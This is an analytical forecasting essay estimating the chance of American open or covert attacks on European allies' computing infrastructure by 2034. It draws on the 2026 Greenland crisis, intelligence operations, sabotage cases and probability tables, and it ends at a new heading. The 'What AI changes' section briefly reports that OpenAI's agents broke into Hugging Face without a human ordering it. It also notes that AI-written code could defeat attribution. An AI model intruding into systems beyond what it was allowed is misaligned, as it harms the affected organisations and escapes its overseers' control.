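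The US strikes on Iran and Venezuela are weak evidence of danger to Europe because neither country is a European ally. A government willing to attack allies might have bombed Iran, but so might one that attacks only adversaries. Threats of force against an ally, such as those over Greenland, are better evidence because a government that attacked only adversaries would have much less reason to make them.

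The longer record also supports the reply. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam, invaded Grenada and Iraq, and bombed Libya, but it attacked no European ally during that period. It did bomb Yugoslavia, which was in Europe but outside NATO, so being in Europe evidently did not by itself protect a country.

The events of 2026 still justify raising the estimate somewhat. The Maduro raid was over long before Congress voted on it, and an attack on a computing site could be just as brief. The president also faced few consequences for acting without authorisation, which his successors will have noticed. They matter more to this forecast than he does, because nearly six of its eight years come after his term ends in January 2029.

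Doubling the annual rate would be a generous allowance for all this, though the factor of two is a judgement. Doubling is equivalent to asking about 16 years instead of eight. The chance of an open attack on any European ally then rises to 9 per cent with the Jeffreys prior and 17 per cent with Laplace's rule. If one attack in ten hit computing infrastructure, the chance of an open attack on such a site would be 0.9 to 1.7 per cent.

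## The Greenland crisis as the nearest approach to force

The case for doubling the rate of open attacks rests partly on the Greenland crisis, in which an American president refused for a year to rule out taking an ally's territory by force. Greenland has about 57,000 people and one active American base. The dispute ended in an agreement without fighting, but it was probably the closest the United States has come to deliberately attacking a European ally since 1949.

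### From a purchase offer to a tariff threat

Donald Trump talked of buying Greenland during his first term. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called it "an absurd discussion". In December 2024, shortly before he returned to office, Trump called American ownership and control of the island "an absolute necessity". The next month he declined to rule out military or economic force and threatened Denmark with very high tariffs. Vice President JD Vance later visited Pituffik, the American base in north-west Greenland, without an invitation and said in a speech that Denmark had failed the Greenlanders.

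The dispute became a crisis in January 2026, just after the raid on Caracas. On 6 January the administration again refused to rule out military action. Trump said "it may be a choice" between preserving NATO and taking Greenland. In a letter to Norway's prime minister he complained about not receiving the Nobel Peace Prize and wrote that he no longer felt obliged "to think purely of Peace".

Several European allies began sending soldiers to Greenland on 15 January. Two days later Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on goods from eight countries, including Denmark, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The tariff was to start on 1 February, rise to 25 per cent on 1 June and last until he had a deal for the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland". EU leaders said they would not ratify a pending trade agreement with the United States, and on 18 January their ambassadors discussed a €93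 billion package of retaliatory tariffs.

Trump reversed course on 21 January, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos, "I won't use force." After meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he announced the framework of a future deal and dropped the tariffs. Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) suggested that the framework might be only an agreement to reach an agreement. According to The Journal's *Vague details emerge of Trump's Greenland 'deal'*, Trump claimed to have got "everything we wanted", while Denmark called sovereignty a "clear red line" and insisted that NATO could not negotiate on its behalf.

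Quiet negotiations took up most of the next eight months. At the NATO summit in Ankara in July, Trump repeated that American control of Greenland would be better than Danish control. He announced an agreement on 18 September and signed it in New York four days later with Frederiksen and Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen.

### What each side prepared

The known American steps fell well short of preparing an invasion. In June 2025 the Pentagon transferred responsibility for Greenland to Northern Command, the headquarters that defends North America. The Ted Stevens Center's *Enhancing Security Cooperation in the North Atlantic Arctic* (2026) explains that the move integrated the missile-warning and space-surveillance systems at Pituffik base with the rest of North America's air defences. The transfer fits ordinary defence planning at least as well as it fits a takeover. American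 military aircraft also arrived at Pituffik during the January crisis, but a headline listed in DefenseMirror's *Denmark Signs Defense Cooperation Agreement with Canada, Greenland* (2026) describes their arrival as "not tied to Trump".

Reports of intelligence gathering are more suggestive. The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* reported that a member of the American military had asked Denmark's Arctic headquarters for information about Greenland's infrastructure. Danish officials also raised concerns about press reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had assigned agents to spy on Greenland. These remain allegations, and even if they are true, a government hoping to buy the island or win over its politicians would want much of the same information as one planning to invade.

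The lack of a visible build-up is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker would not have needed a force that takes months to assemble. The United States had about 150 personnel in Greenland by 2026, and Denmark's permanent military staff there was about the same size.

Denmark prepared to fight. Its Defence Intelligence Service had mentioned the United States as a potential threat to national security for the first time. By 19 January Denmark had sent 200 extra soldiers to Greenland, and more followed with the head of the army, Major General Peter Boysen, who said he was ready to defend the island. The soldiers brought live ammunition, blood for transfusions and explosives for destroying runways, according to later reports by the Danish broadcaster DR and others. Greenland's government advised residents to keep at least five days' supplies in case of an American attack.

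The deployment was called Operation Arctic Endurance, and its commander in Greenland said publicly that it was an exercise to prepare for Russian activity. Outside analysts thought it was a tripwire, a force too small to stop an invasion but large enough to make one politically damaging for the invader. The invader would have had to fight or capture soldiers from several allied countries, whose governments could not then have treated the matter as Denmark's problem alone. Sources in the Danish government and in the Danish and foreign armed forces later confirmed that this was its purpose.

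Most allied contributions were tiny. France initially sent up to 15 soldiers, Germany sent 15, Norway and the Netherlands sent two people each, and Britain and Belgium sent one each. Italy's defence minister likened the numbers to "the start of a joke", and neither Italy nor Poland took part.

The Danish preparations show that people with access to secret intelligence took an attack seriously, but not that they thought it likely. A government might reasonably send blood and explosives to Greenland even if it put the chance of an invasion at 2 or 3 per cent, because being unprepared would be so much worse than preparing needlessly.

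### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump claimed on 18 September that the deal gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland", according to The Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026). He went further at campaign events. FactCheck.org's *Explaining the U.S. Defense Agreement with Greenland and Denmark* (2026) quotes him telling a Michigan rally that "we own Greenland", and elsewhere describing an "acquisition" for "zero dollars". Frederiksen said the agreement respected Denmark's sovereignty and territorial integrity.

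The official text supports her on sovereignty. In the preamble to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, the three governments reaffirm the kingdom's sovereignty and recognise the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The agreement lets the United States expand its activities at Pituffik and open new defence areas at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east, once all sides agree on the technical details. American aircraft and vessels also get overflight, landing and undersea rights throughout Greenland, according to Hindustan Times' *Denmark's parliament unanimously ratifies Greenland security deal with US*.

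"Permanent" is a fair description, since the agreement has no expiry date. *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026) lists other terms that Washington can count as gains. The United States gets a say over sensitive foreign investments, and countries outside NATO need the consent of all three governments to build military facilities. If Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take on the existing defence obligations.

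The two sides have also disagreed about who approves further bases. A senior American official told Fox News that Denmark and Greenland would be consulted but would have no power of approval. Under Article IV the United States "may establish additional defense areas", but the parties must "decide implementation details based on mutual agreement" in a joint committee. If they fail to agree within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The article has no rule for a deadlock among ministers. A future president who wanted a dispute could use the article's wording to start one, because Washington can argue that only the details need Danish consent, and Copenhagen can reply that the location and size of a base are among the details.

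Much of this was available before the crisis. The Stockholm research institute ISDP (2026) explains that the 1951 defence agreement already allowed new American defence areas if NATO deemed them necessary and Denmark and Greenland consented. One change is that either side can now propose a base on its own initiative and justify it by the defence of the American continent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute asked in *What Stands Out in the US-Greenland-Denmark Agreement* (2026) whether anything would change after decades of permissive rules. Washington had not yet told Copenhagen of any plans for new bases when Denmark's parliament voted in November, according to enikos.gr's *Ομόφωνο «ναι» της Δανίας στη συμφωνία ασφαλείας με τις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of reporting by the *Guardian*.

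Greenland's parliament ratified the agreement on 3 November 2026 with 16 votes in favour and seven abstentions, and Denmark's did so on 19 November by 109 votes to none. The US Senate has no vote because the deal is an executive agreement, not a treaty. Accounts of the final step differ. According to CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers*, the agreement takes effect once Denmark and Greenland notify Washington in a diplomatic note. The Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, said the only remaining step was for Trump to notify Congress.

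*Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Rasmussen thought the deal "removes all uncertainty" about Greenland but warned that trust in the United States needed rebuilding. A week after the Danish vote, a reporter asked Trump about withdrawing troops from Europe. Trump complained that the allies had not helped him against Iran, then said he felt "a little bit differently" because "we got Greenland". Danish officials called the claim inaccurate, according to *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim* (Percival, 2026).

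The agreement settles the dispute for now but offers limited protection against a president determined to reopen it. The United States had already recognised Danish sovereignty over Greenland in the 1951 agreement, and this did not prevent the threats of 2025 and 2026.

### Forecasts of an invasion

Predictions at the time varied widely. *Why the US Wants Greenland and the Risks for Transatlantic Unraveling*, from the law firm Steptoe, did not consider the military option serious, because Denmark was a close ally and "no Venezuela". It expected Washington to look for other means of pressure. CNA's *Trump declares victory in Greenland* had argued in January that the United States, a founding member of NATO, could become a direct threat to another member's territory. Steptoe's forecast proved more accurate, since Trump threatened tariffs and sent no troops.

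However, one peaceful outcome is only weak evidence of which forecasts were good. If one forecaster had given an invasion a 1 per cent chance and another 10 per cent, they would have given peace 99 and 90 per cent, so the outcome favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. It would take eight such crises, all ending peacefully, to favour the first forecaster by more than two to one.

Forecasts of an invasion are also easy to confuse with forecasts that the United States would acquire Greenland. An acquisition could be a voluntary sale, so its probability can be much higher than that of an attack. After the September agreement, Trump's claim to own Greenland could cause a dispute over any question that did not define "acquire", although a question that required a transfer of sovereignty would resolve No. Polymarket's ruling on Venezuela suggests that a brief seizure of one airfield might not have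 counted as an invasion.

### What ended the threat

Trump backed down four days after he threatened the tariffs, while several kinds of pressure were building. The order of events in Davos helps somewhat to separate their effects. He ruled out force in his speech but dropped the tariffs only after meeting Rutte, so NATO's mediation explains the end of the tariff threat better than the end of the military one, unless the two men had agreed on the outline of a deal beforehand. However, Bloomberg's *Trump’s NATO Deal Would Mean US Mining and Missiles in Greenland* (2026) credits the framework with persuading Trump to defuse the crisis. According to a European official, the framework covered American missiles, mining rights intended to keep Chinese interests out, and a larger NATO presence.

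Republicans in Congress gave Trump little support. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called the threats "completely inappropriate", and members of both parties travelled to Copenhagen to show support for Denmark. This opposition could not bind the president, but it showed him that an invasion would split his party. A YouGov poll found that 8 per cent of Americans supported an invasion and 73 per cent opposed it, which made it safe for Republicans to object. The public had probably never favoured an invasion, so public opinion does not explain why Trump backed down on 21 January in particular.

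Financial markets may have mattered too. In April 2025 Trump paused most of his new worldwide tariffs after a sell-off in US government bonds, and the January dispute threatened another trade war. But fear of a trade war better explains why he dropped the January tariffs than why he renounced force.

It is impossible to tell whether the allied deployment helped change Trump's mind without knowing what his advisers told him. At first it provoked him, and he called it "a very dangerous situation" as he announced the tariffs. The German team left on 18 January, as planned, so the tripwire force had lost some of its foreign soldiers before he backed down. But Danish troops were still arriving, and the allies had shown that they might send more.

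Many observers think these restraints worked. The International Bar Association's *Greenland security agreement signals critical moment for middle powers* reports that the agreement has been widely seen as a victory for the collective strength of middle powers. ECFR's *Nuuk-lear standoff* said the January climbdown avoided a "slippery slope toward a militarised crisis between NATO allies".

Others see the threat as a bargaining move that Trump never meant to carry out. If so, it gained him little beyond a success to advertise before the midterm elections. According to the Washington Examiner's *US special envoy to Greenland reveals key details on new deal*, Trump's own envoy, Jeff Landry, wrote that the January framework built on the defence agreements of 1941 and 1951. The German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale* predicted that the benefits of a broader agreement would be "hard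 to discern", since Denmark and Greenland already had policies on many of the issues.

These two readings are compatible. A president who makes a threat for leverage will drop it when it becomes too damaging or when somebody offers him a respectable way out, and both happened in January. The limited American preparations and the small concessions he accepted fit this combination better than a serious plan to invade. His remarks in Ankara suggest that he dropped the threat but still wants Greenland.

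Luck may also have helped keep the crisis from turning violent. Danish soldiers with live ammunition were on the same island as an American base while their governments distrusted each other, and a misread flight or a nervous sentry could have caused deaths that neither side intended. DW reported relief in Greenland that military escalation had been averted "for now", but noted that the tone in Washington could change at any time. Still, an accidental clash would not have been a deliberate attack, and both governments would have had strong reasons to contain it.

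The crisis might make future threats more or less likely. A CNA analysis warns that the agreement rewards months of coercion against an ally, and a later president might conclude that threats work. A more careful successor might notice that Trump alarmed the whole alliance to obtain rights the United States largely already had.

### How far one averted case should move the estimate

One way to use a near miss is to count it as a fraction of an attack. If the January 2026 crisis had a 10 per cent chance of ending in an American attack, it counts as a tenth of one. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of at least one open attack on a European ally in the next eight years is 1 − (77/85)^(0.5 + *w*), where *w* is the fraction. This is a rule of thumb, but it shows how much the estimate depends on one's judgement of the crisis.

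| Judged chance that the crisis would end in an attack | Chance of an open attack on a European ally by the end of 2034 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 9.4% |

A 5 to 10 per cent chance of force seems reasonable for the crisis, given the gap between Trump's words and the known American preparations. This is a judgement, and someone who gives more weight to the fears of Denmark's intelligence service could defend a higher figure. On the 5 to 10 per cent estimate, Greenland raises the chance of an attack on some ally by no more than one percentage point.

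Doubling the annual rate, as in the count of open attacks, raises the chance to 9 per cent. Counting the Greenland crisis as about 45 per cent of an attack would have the same effect. The doubling therefore already allows generously for the crisis, and raising the estimate again would count it twice.

The crisis also gives no reason to raise the estimate that one in ten attacks would hit computing infrastructure. Trump wanted territory, and he argued in Davos that the United States could not defend Greenland "on a lease". He did not threaten any data centre, laboratory or chip plant in Denmark or elsewhere in Europe. Some Europeans feared in January that Washington would cut off their American cloud services, but it would have done so through legal measures rather than force. The estimate for an open attack on a computing site can therefore remain at 0.9 to 1.7 per cent.

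## Counting sabotage and cyber operations among allies

An open US attack on a European ally since 1949, such as a bombing, would be public knowledge, so the count of open attacks is reliable. Covert attacks can't be counted reliably because governments keep their part in them out of the record. The known cases include a great deal of American spying on European allies, at least one operation that deleted files on other countries' servers, and a kidnapping, but no proven act of American sabotage on an ally's soil. How strongly this suggests that no such sabotage took place depends on how often such secrets come out.

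### Spying, which usually leaves the system working

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages. Italy, Greece, Portugal and Turkey, all NATO members, were among the buyers. The BND left the arrangement in 1993, but the CIA kept its share until 2018. Journalists at *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the scheme in 2020 after obtaining the agencies' internal histories of it.

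Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, broke into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company and a supplier to the EU institutions in Brussels, in about 2010. Belgacom discovered the intrusion in 2013, and documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), soon pointed to GCHQ. The intruders intended only to spy, but the clean-up cost Belgacom several million euros. The forecast excludes spying, so the case does not count as an attack despite that cost.

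Denmark's military intelligence service gave the NSA access to internet cables that run through the country. The Danish broadcaster DR reported in 2021 that the NSA had used this access between 2012 and 2014 to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Norway and Sweden, including German Chancellor Angela Merkel. A host country's intelligence service can therefore take part in an operation, which makes an official complaint less likely.

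American and British intelligence agencies have evidently had deep access to European networks for decades. In some cases they could probably have used it to cause damage, and nobody has shown that they did. This supports a low estimate, but the agencies also have a selfish reason to be careful, since wrecking a network destroys a source of intelligence. Their restraint might not last if the US government came to care more about stopping a European project than about watching it.

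### Deleting Islamic State files on other countries' servers

US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, faced that choice in 2016, when it planned Operation Glowing Symphony against the online media of the Islamic State. Its operators obtained passwords to the group's administrator accounts, deleted videos and other material, and locked the propagandists out. The files were on commercial servers around the world. *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017) reported that the Pentagon had listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might host them. Washington notified about 15 of these countries, and Cyber Command acted in only five or six.

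The notifications followed weeks of argument in the White House. The heads of the CIA and FBI, the secretary of state and the director of national intelligence wanted to tell the host countries, especially allies, because they needed those governments' help against terrorism and crime. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Cyber Command argued that existing authority did not require notice, that the operation would do no collateral harm, and that a warning might leak. Germany was the hardest case because the NSA's interception of Merkel's calls had already caused a row there. One former official asked Nakashima to imagine how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States.

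Declassified records broadly support this account. Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, found that at least one agency formally objected, and that resolving the objection took so long that Cyber Command could not carry out part of the operation as designed. A former official said some of the dispute was about whether to collect intelligence from the Islamic State's accounts or destroy them. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, notes that the task force's orders set no geographical limit on its pursuit of the group's networks. The government redacted almost all of the plan for notifying other countries but left in the names of Israeli and Dutch contact points.

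Cyber Command also asked GCHQ for help, according to a memo that Cox described in Motherboard. Cyber Command staff later proposed passing some targets to allies. Defense News' *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) explains that allies sometimes have better access or fewer legal restrictions at home. If an ally agreed to delete files on its own territory, a count of American operations might not include the deletion.

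Cyber Command probably altered data in Europe, but the list of countries where it acted is still secret. The results were modest. After about a month, American intelligence officers concluded that the Islamic State was restoring its material or moving it to new servers.

An earlier operation shows that the worry about collateral harm was reasonable. In 2008 the US military shut down an extremist web forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had been running as a trap. *The Washington Post* reported in 2010 that the shutdown had accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. The forecast excludes accidental spillover, although it would have affected the German server owners much as a deliberate attack would.

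### Covert action in Milan

The Abu Omar case is the clearest example of the United States breaking an ally's law by force. On 17 February 2003, CIA officers and Italian helpers seized Hassan Mustafa Osama Nasr, an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar, from a street in Milan. They flew him to Egypt, where he says interrogators tortured him. Italy had granted him asylum. Its police were already investigating him for links to terrorism, and the abduction disrupted their inquiry.

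Italian prosecutors identified the team partly from its mobile phone records. In 2009 a Milan court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, but none has gone to prison in Italy. Successive Italian governments showed little interest in having them extradited, and Italian presidents later granted several pardons. The affair did no lasting harm to relations between the two countries.

The abduction doesn't belong in a count of sabotage, since it damaged no property and its target was a suspected terrorist. But it shows that the CIA was willing to act illegally in an allied city when it thought the stakes were high enough, and that the ally's government preferred not to pursue the matter. Losing a laboratory or data centre, however, would hurt the ally itself.

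### Friendly states and sabotage

Friendly states have probably sabotaged European industry at least twice. In April 1979 explosives damaged reactor parts in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, days before their French manufacturer was due to ship them to Iraq. An unknown group of environmentalists claimed responsibility. Historians and journalists widely attribute the bombing to Israel, which feared Iraq would use the reactor to build nuclear weapons. Israel has never acknowledged it. France went ahead with the project, and in 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor near Baghdad.

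This is the closest precedent for sabotaging a European technology company to keep its product from a rival. If Israel was responsible, it wanted to stop what the factory was about to deliver and had no other quarrel with the factory. The sabotage only delayed the delivery.

France itself carried out sabotage in a friendly country in 1985, when its agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, New Zealand, and killed a photographer. New Zealand police caught two of the agents within days, and France admitted responsibility after about ten weeks. Together with La Seyne, the case shows that democracies sometimes carry out sabotage in one another's territory.

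On 26 September 2022, explosions in the Baltic Sea ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, built to carry Russian gas to Germany. German prosecutors blame a team of seven who sailed from Rostock on a chartered yacht. The alleged leader, Serhii Kuznetsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, went on trial in Hamburg on 14 October 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026). The charges include a war crime, and he denies involvement. His lawyers argued that Ukrainian secrecy rules prevented him from defending himself, but the court rejected that argument on 27 October, according to Anews' *German court orders Nord Stream sabotage trial of former Ukrainian officer* (2026). The trial should last until February 2027. A second suspect is in Croatia awaiting a decision on his extradition.

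Prosecutors say the group acted for Ukrainian state bodies, which Outlook India's *Who Is Serhii Kuznetsov, The Ukrainian Ex-Officer On Trial Over Nord Stream?* describes as unidentified. The Ukrainian government denies involvement. Some press reports say Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the army chief at the time, oversaw the operation without President Zelensky's knowledge. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

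The rival claim is that the United States sabotaged the Nord Stream pipelines. The American journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 2023, relying on one unnamed source, that US Navy divers had planted the explosives in June 2022 with Norwegian help and that President Biden had made the decision. Kurir's *OPTUŽEN UKRAJINAC*, a Serbian news report, also reports the Pentagon's denial. President Putin blamed the "Anglo-Saxons", meaning the United States and Britain, and both countries denied it, according to DC News' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*.

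American responsibility for the Nord Stream sabotage is possible but unlikely, and the case should not count as an American attack. Washington had a motive, since it had long opposed the pipelines, and Biden said in February 2022 that the United States would "bring an end" to Nord Stream 2 if Russia invaded Ukraine. But the only other support for Hersh's account is his single source, while the German case includes named suspects, a yacht and traces of explosives found on board. News organisations reported in 2023 that the CIA had learned of a Ukrainian plan beforehand and advised against it. Even if that is true, it does not mean the CIA directed the plan.

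European governments have not agreed on how to treat the Nord Stream sabotage. UNN's *Nord Stream case* (2025) reports that a Polish judge refused to extradite a suspect, reasoning that the attack was an act of a "just war", while Italy's courts did not accept that argument and sent another suspect, Kuznetsov, to Germany. Germany continued to support Ukraine. A state that sabotages an ally's infrastructure may therefore face few consequences if the ally needs that state for other reasons.

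### Snowden's claim of sleeping implants

In Oliver Stone's film *Snowden* (2016), the character based on Snowden says the NSA hid dormant programs in Japan's power grid, dams and hospitals, ready to shut them down if Japan ever stopped being an ally. He says the agency did the same in other countries, including Germany and Austria. Stone has said this allegation came from Snowden himself.

Parts of the claim are plausible. The leaked documents show that the NSA had placed hidden software on tens of thousands of machines worldwide by 2013, and US law allows the military to prepare foreign networks for later operations. Spying tools have also been used to prepare for sabotage. *Equation Group* (Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and Borrett, 2022) describes Flame, a spying program that US and Israeli agencies reportedly developed, as preparation for sabotage in Iran.

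However, none of the published Snowden documents shows implants meant for sabotage in an ally's infrastructure, and no European company or government has announced finding one. Snowden worked in Japan around 2010, and most of the equipment from that time is no longer in use, so even if the account is true, it is weak evidence about what is in place in 2026. American agencies probably have hidden access to some European systems today, but there is no proof that they have prepared any of it for sabotage. Even if they have, the forecast's rules do not count unused access as an attack.

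### What the incident databases can count

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute data cannot show how many operations the United States has carried out against allies. Version 2.0 has 433 incidents between states from 2000 to 2020, but the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* explains that the dataset covers only active international rivals. That excludes pairs such as the United States and Germany, so the data would contain no American attacks on Germany however many there had been. The data are still a useful guide to how rivals behave. Spying made up 61 per cent of the incidents, simple disruption 28 per cent, and more serious damage to systems about 11 per cent.

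The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) has a wider scope. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* holds 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, and its *Europe* (2026) reports 1,710 tracked incidents against European targets by June 2026. Neither total separates American operations from the rest. The best substitute for a count of American operations is EuRepoC's profile of the Equation Group, the name security companies gave to a team of hackers they link to the NSA.

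Zettl-Schabath and colleagues attribute about one recorded attack a year to the Equation Group since 2001, or possibly 1996, for a total of 20 to 30 by the time they wrote. Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are among the 36 places it targeted most often. The only physical damage they list is from Stuxnet, the program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant between 2008 and 2010. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* entry also lists Britain among the suspected victims and classes the activity as espionage. On this evidence, at most about two dozen recorded operations spied on European allies, and none caused physical damage there.

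By contrast, EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) found a disruptive element in more than 69 per cent of the operations attributed to Russian actors.

The count of Western operations is certainly too low. EuRepoC relies on public sources, so it misses whatever nobody reports. Western security companies sell to Western governments and have little reason to expose them. The Russian firm Kaspersky revealed the Equation Group in 2015. In 2022 the Chinese firm Pangu Lab described an intrusion that it had noticed in 2013 and linked to the NSA. *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (Schneier, 2022) quotes Pangu Lab's claim of more than 287 targets in 45 countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain. A Chinese company has its own reasons to make such a claim, but Pangu Lab did match its findings with tools that another group had leaked.

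Sabotage is harder to overlook than spying, because the owner of a data centre knows when it has stopped working. The attacker's identity can still stay hidden. A secret American attack would most likely be among the incidents that investigators have attributed to accidents, criminals or Russia. CSIS's *Enter Europe’s Cyber Deterrence* cites 219 suspected Russian acts of sabotage and similar hostile activity in Europe from 2014 to 2025, and a separate German count of 321 cases of sabotage in Germany in 2025 alone. The totals clearly use different definitions, but either way there are enough incidents to give an American saboteur good cover. Europe also depends heavily on American cyber capabilities, so the victim of an American attack might ask the United States to help investigate it.

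### How long the secrets lasted

The delay between an operation and its exposure has ranged from six months to half a century.

| Operation | Began | Public | Delay in years | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of Crypto AG | 1970 | 2020 | 50 | Internal histories reached journalists |
| Equation Group spying | 2001 | 2015 | 14 | A Russian security company |
| Abduction of Abu Omar | 2003 | 2005 | 2 | Italian prosecutors |
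| Stuxnet | 2008 | 2012 | 4 | Researchers found it in 2010; officials later talked to the press |
| British intrusion into Belgacom | About 2010 | 2013 | 3 | The victim found it; leaked documents named GCHQ |
| Spying through Danish cables | 2012 | 2021 | 9 | Sources spoke to DR |
| Glowing Symphony | 2016 | 2017 | Under 1 | Officials talked to the press |

The median is four years, but the table omits operations that are still secret, so the true figure must be longer. The explosion at La Seyne has not been officially attributed after 47 years. Bringing the first Nord Stream suspect to trial took four years, with several countries investigating and the German government not wanting to find Ukraine responsible.

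The two most physical American operations, the abduction and Stuxnet, both became public within four years. Physical operations need more people and leave more evidence. They also give the victim a reason to investigate, whereas Crypto AG's customers did not know anything was wrong.

### Who has to approve

US law on covert action makes no exception for allies. The president must issue a finding that the operation supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. The finding may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or US statutes, but the law does not bar it from authorising breaches of other countries' laws. The president normally reports the finding to the intelligence committees of Congress before the operation starts, but can limit the report to eight senior members in extraordinary circumstances. The members informed cannot veto the operation,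 though they can object in private or later try to cut off its funding.

The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours after it takes place, so Congress may not learn of the damage until it is done. President Obama's secret 2012 directive generally called for the consent of any country where an operation would have effects, though it allowed exceptions. His rules also required long consultation between agencies, which gave the CIA, the State Department and the FBI a chance to object in 2016.

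Frustration over that episode helped persuade the first Trump administration to replace the rules in 2018. The new rules, which are classified, require less review by other agencies, according to Volz. By January 2020 commanders were working under a process that favours action by default, according to a senior Pentagon adviser in a trade report that SDQuébec (2020) republished.

The change matters for Europe because the officials who lost influence were the ones who had spoken up for allies. It has probably made third-party operations on European servers more frequent. It is weaker evidence about sabotage of a European company, which would be too serious for routine approval. Such a plan would still reach the president, and many people would have to know of it. The main safeguard would then be the judgement of the president and his or her chosen advisers.

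### What AI changes

AI has made intrusions easier. If OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without a human ordering it, a government that wanted to could presumably organise a better attack.

Cheap AI labour helps the United States less than it helps poorer states and criminals. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues cite an estimate that the NSA's former hacking unit already had more than 1,000 specialists. A former defence official said Glowing Symphony "didn't require exquisite tools". Disagreements among officials about Germany and other allies delayed the operation for weeks, and an AI system would not have resolved them.

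Causing physical damage was technically harder. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* (2024) counted only nine publicly known cases of malicious software designed for industrial control systems, and destructive effects were rarer still. Data centres rely on similar systems for power and cooling. The 2026 models may make such attacks easier, and a count from 2024 can't show whether they do. But the cases are probably rare because states are cautious as well as because the work is difficult.

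AI can also raise or lower the chance of getting caught. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward, and a state would have no reason to come forward. Investigators have often tied operations to the NSA by comparing code from different break-ins, as Pangu Lab did, and an AI system that wrote new code each time would remove that clue. But defenders can use the same systems to watch their networks and search years of old records, which could expose past operations sooner. If the NSA used a commercial model, the company that supplied it might also have records of its use.

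Together, these changes make covert sabotage somewhat easier and the attacker harder to identify, though the victim will probably notice sooner. More hacking by others also makes a US operation harder to distinguish from the rest. On balance, the risk of a covert attack rises, but by less than it would if Washington changed its policy.

### From hidden cases to a probability

The public record alone implies a substantial chance of another third-party operation. Cyber Command began work in 2010. If Glowing Symphony is the only such operation in Europe in the 16 years since then, the Jeffreys prior gives a 46 per cent chance of another in the next eight years. American officials have told reporters that Cyber Command disrupted TrickBot, a criminal network of infected computers around the world, in 2020. Adding that case raises the figure to 64 per cent. Since most such operations stay secret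 and the approval rules are looser than in 2016, the true chance is probably above 95 per cent, though that figure is a judgement.

The calculation for covert attacks has to allow for secrecy. If an attack in a given year would have had a 60 per cent chance of becoming public by now, the absence of a known attack that year counts as 0.6 of a year without one. The sum of these fractions replaces the 77 years in the Jeffreys formula. The table covers any covert American sabotage of a European ally, whatever the target. The last column doubles the annual rate, as for open attacks.

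| Assumed chance that a hidden attack comes out | Usable years since 1949 | Chance by the end of 2034 | With the annual rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, and at once | 77 | 5% | 9% |
| 10% in each year | 68 | 5% | 10% |
| 3% in each year | 48 | 7% | 13% |
| Half never come out; 3% in each year for the rest | 24 | 13% | 23% |

Secrecy affects the estimate less than one might expect. Even if each attack had only a 3 per cent chance of exposure each year, most attacks from the Cold War, when the CIA was very active in Europe, would be public by now. Starting the count in 2010, with a 10 per cent annual chance of exposure, would give an estimate of 28 per cent before any doubling. But such a short and incomplete record provides little evidence, so most of that figure comes from the prior.

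A separate check uses other countries' behaviour. If Israel was behind La Seyne and Ukraine behind Nord Stream, friendly states have sabotaged industrial property in or near Europe twice in 77 years. That implies a 22 per cent chance of another case in the next eight years. If the United States accounts for a quarter of this risk, which is a guess, its share is about 6 per cent, close to the figures in the table before doubling.

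A fair guess is that one in four covert attacks would hit computing infrastructure and do enough harm to count. This is higher than the one in ten used for open attacks because covert operations are likely to be cyber operations, which strike computers, but many of them would not cause a day's outage or a €10 million loss. With the rates doubled to allow for the threats over Greenland, the looser rules and AI, the chance of a covert attack on European computing infrastructure comes to between 2 and 6 per cent. The lower half of that range is more plausible, because the top requires half of all sabotage to stay secret forever, and the known physical operations did not stay secret for long.

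## Whether a lead in AI gives a reason to attack

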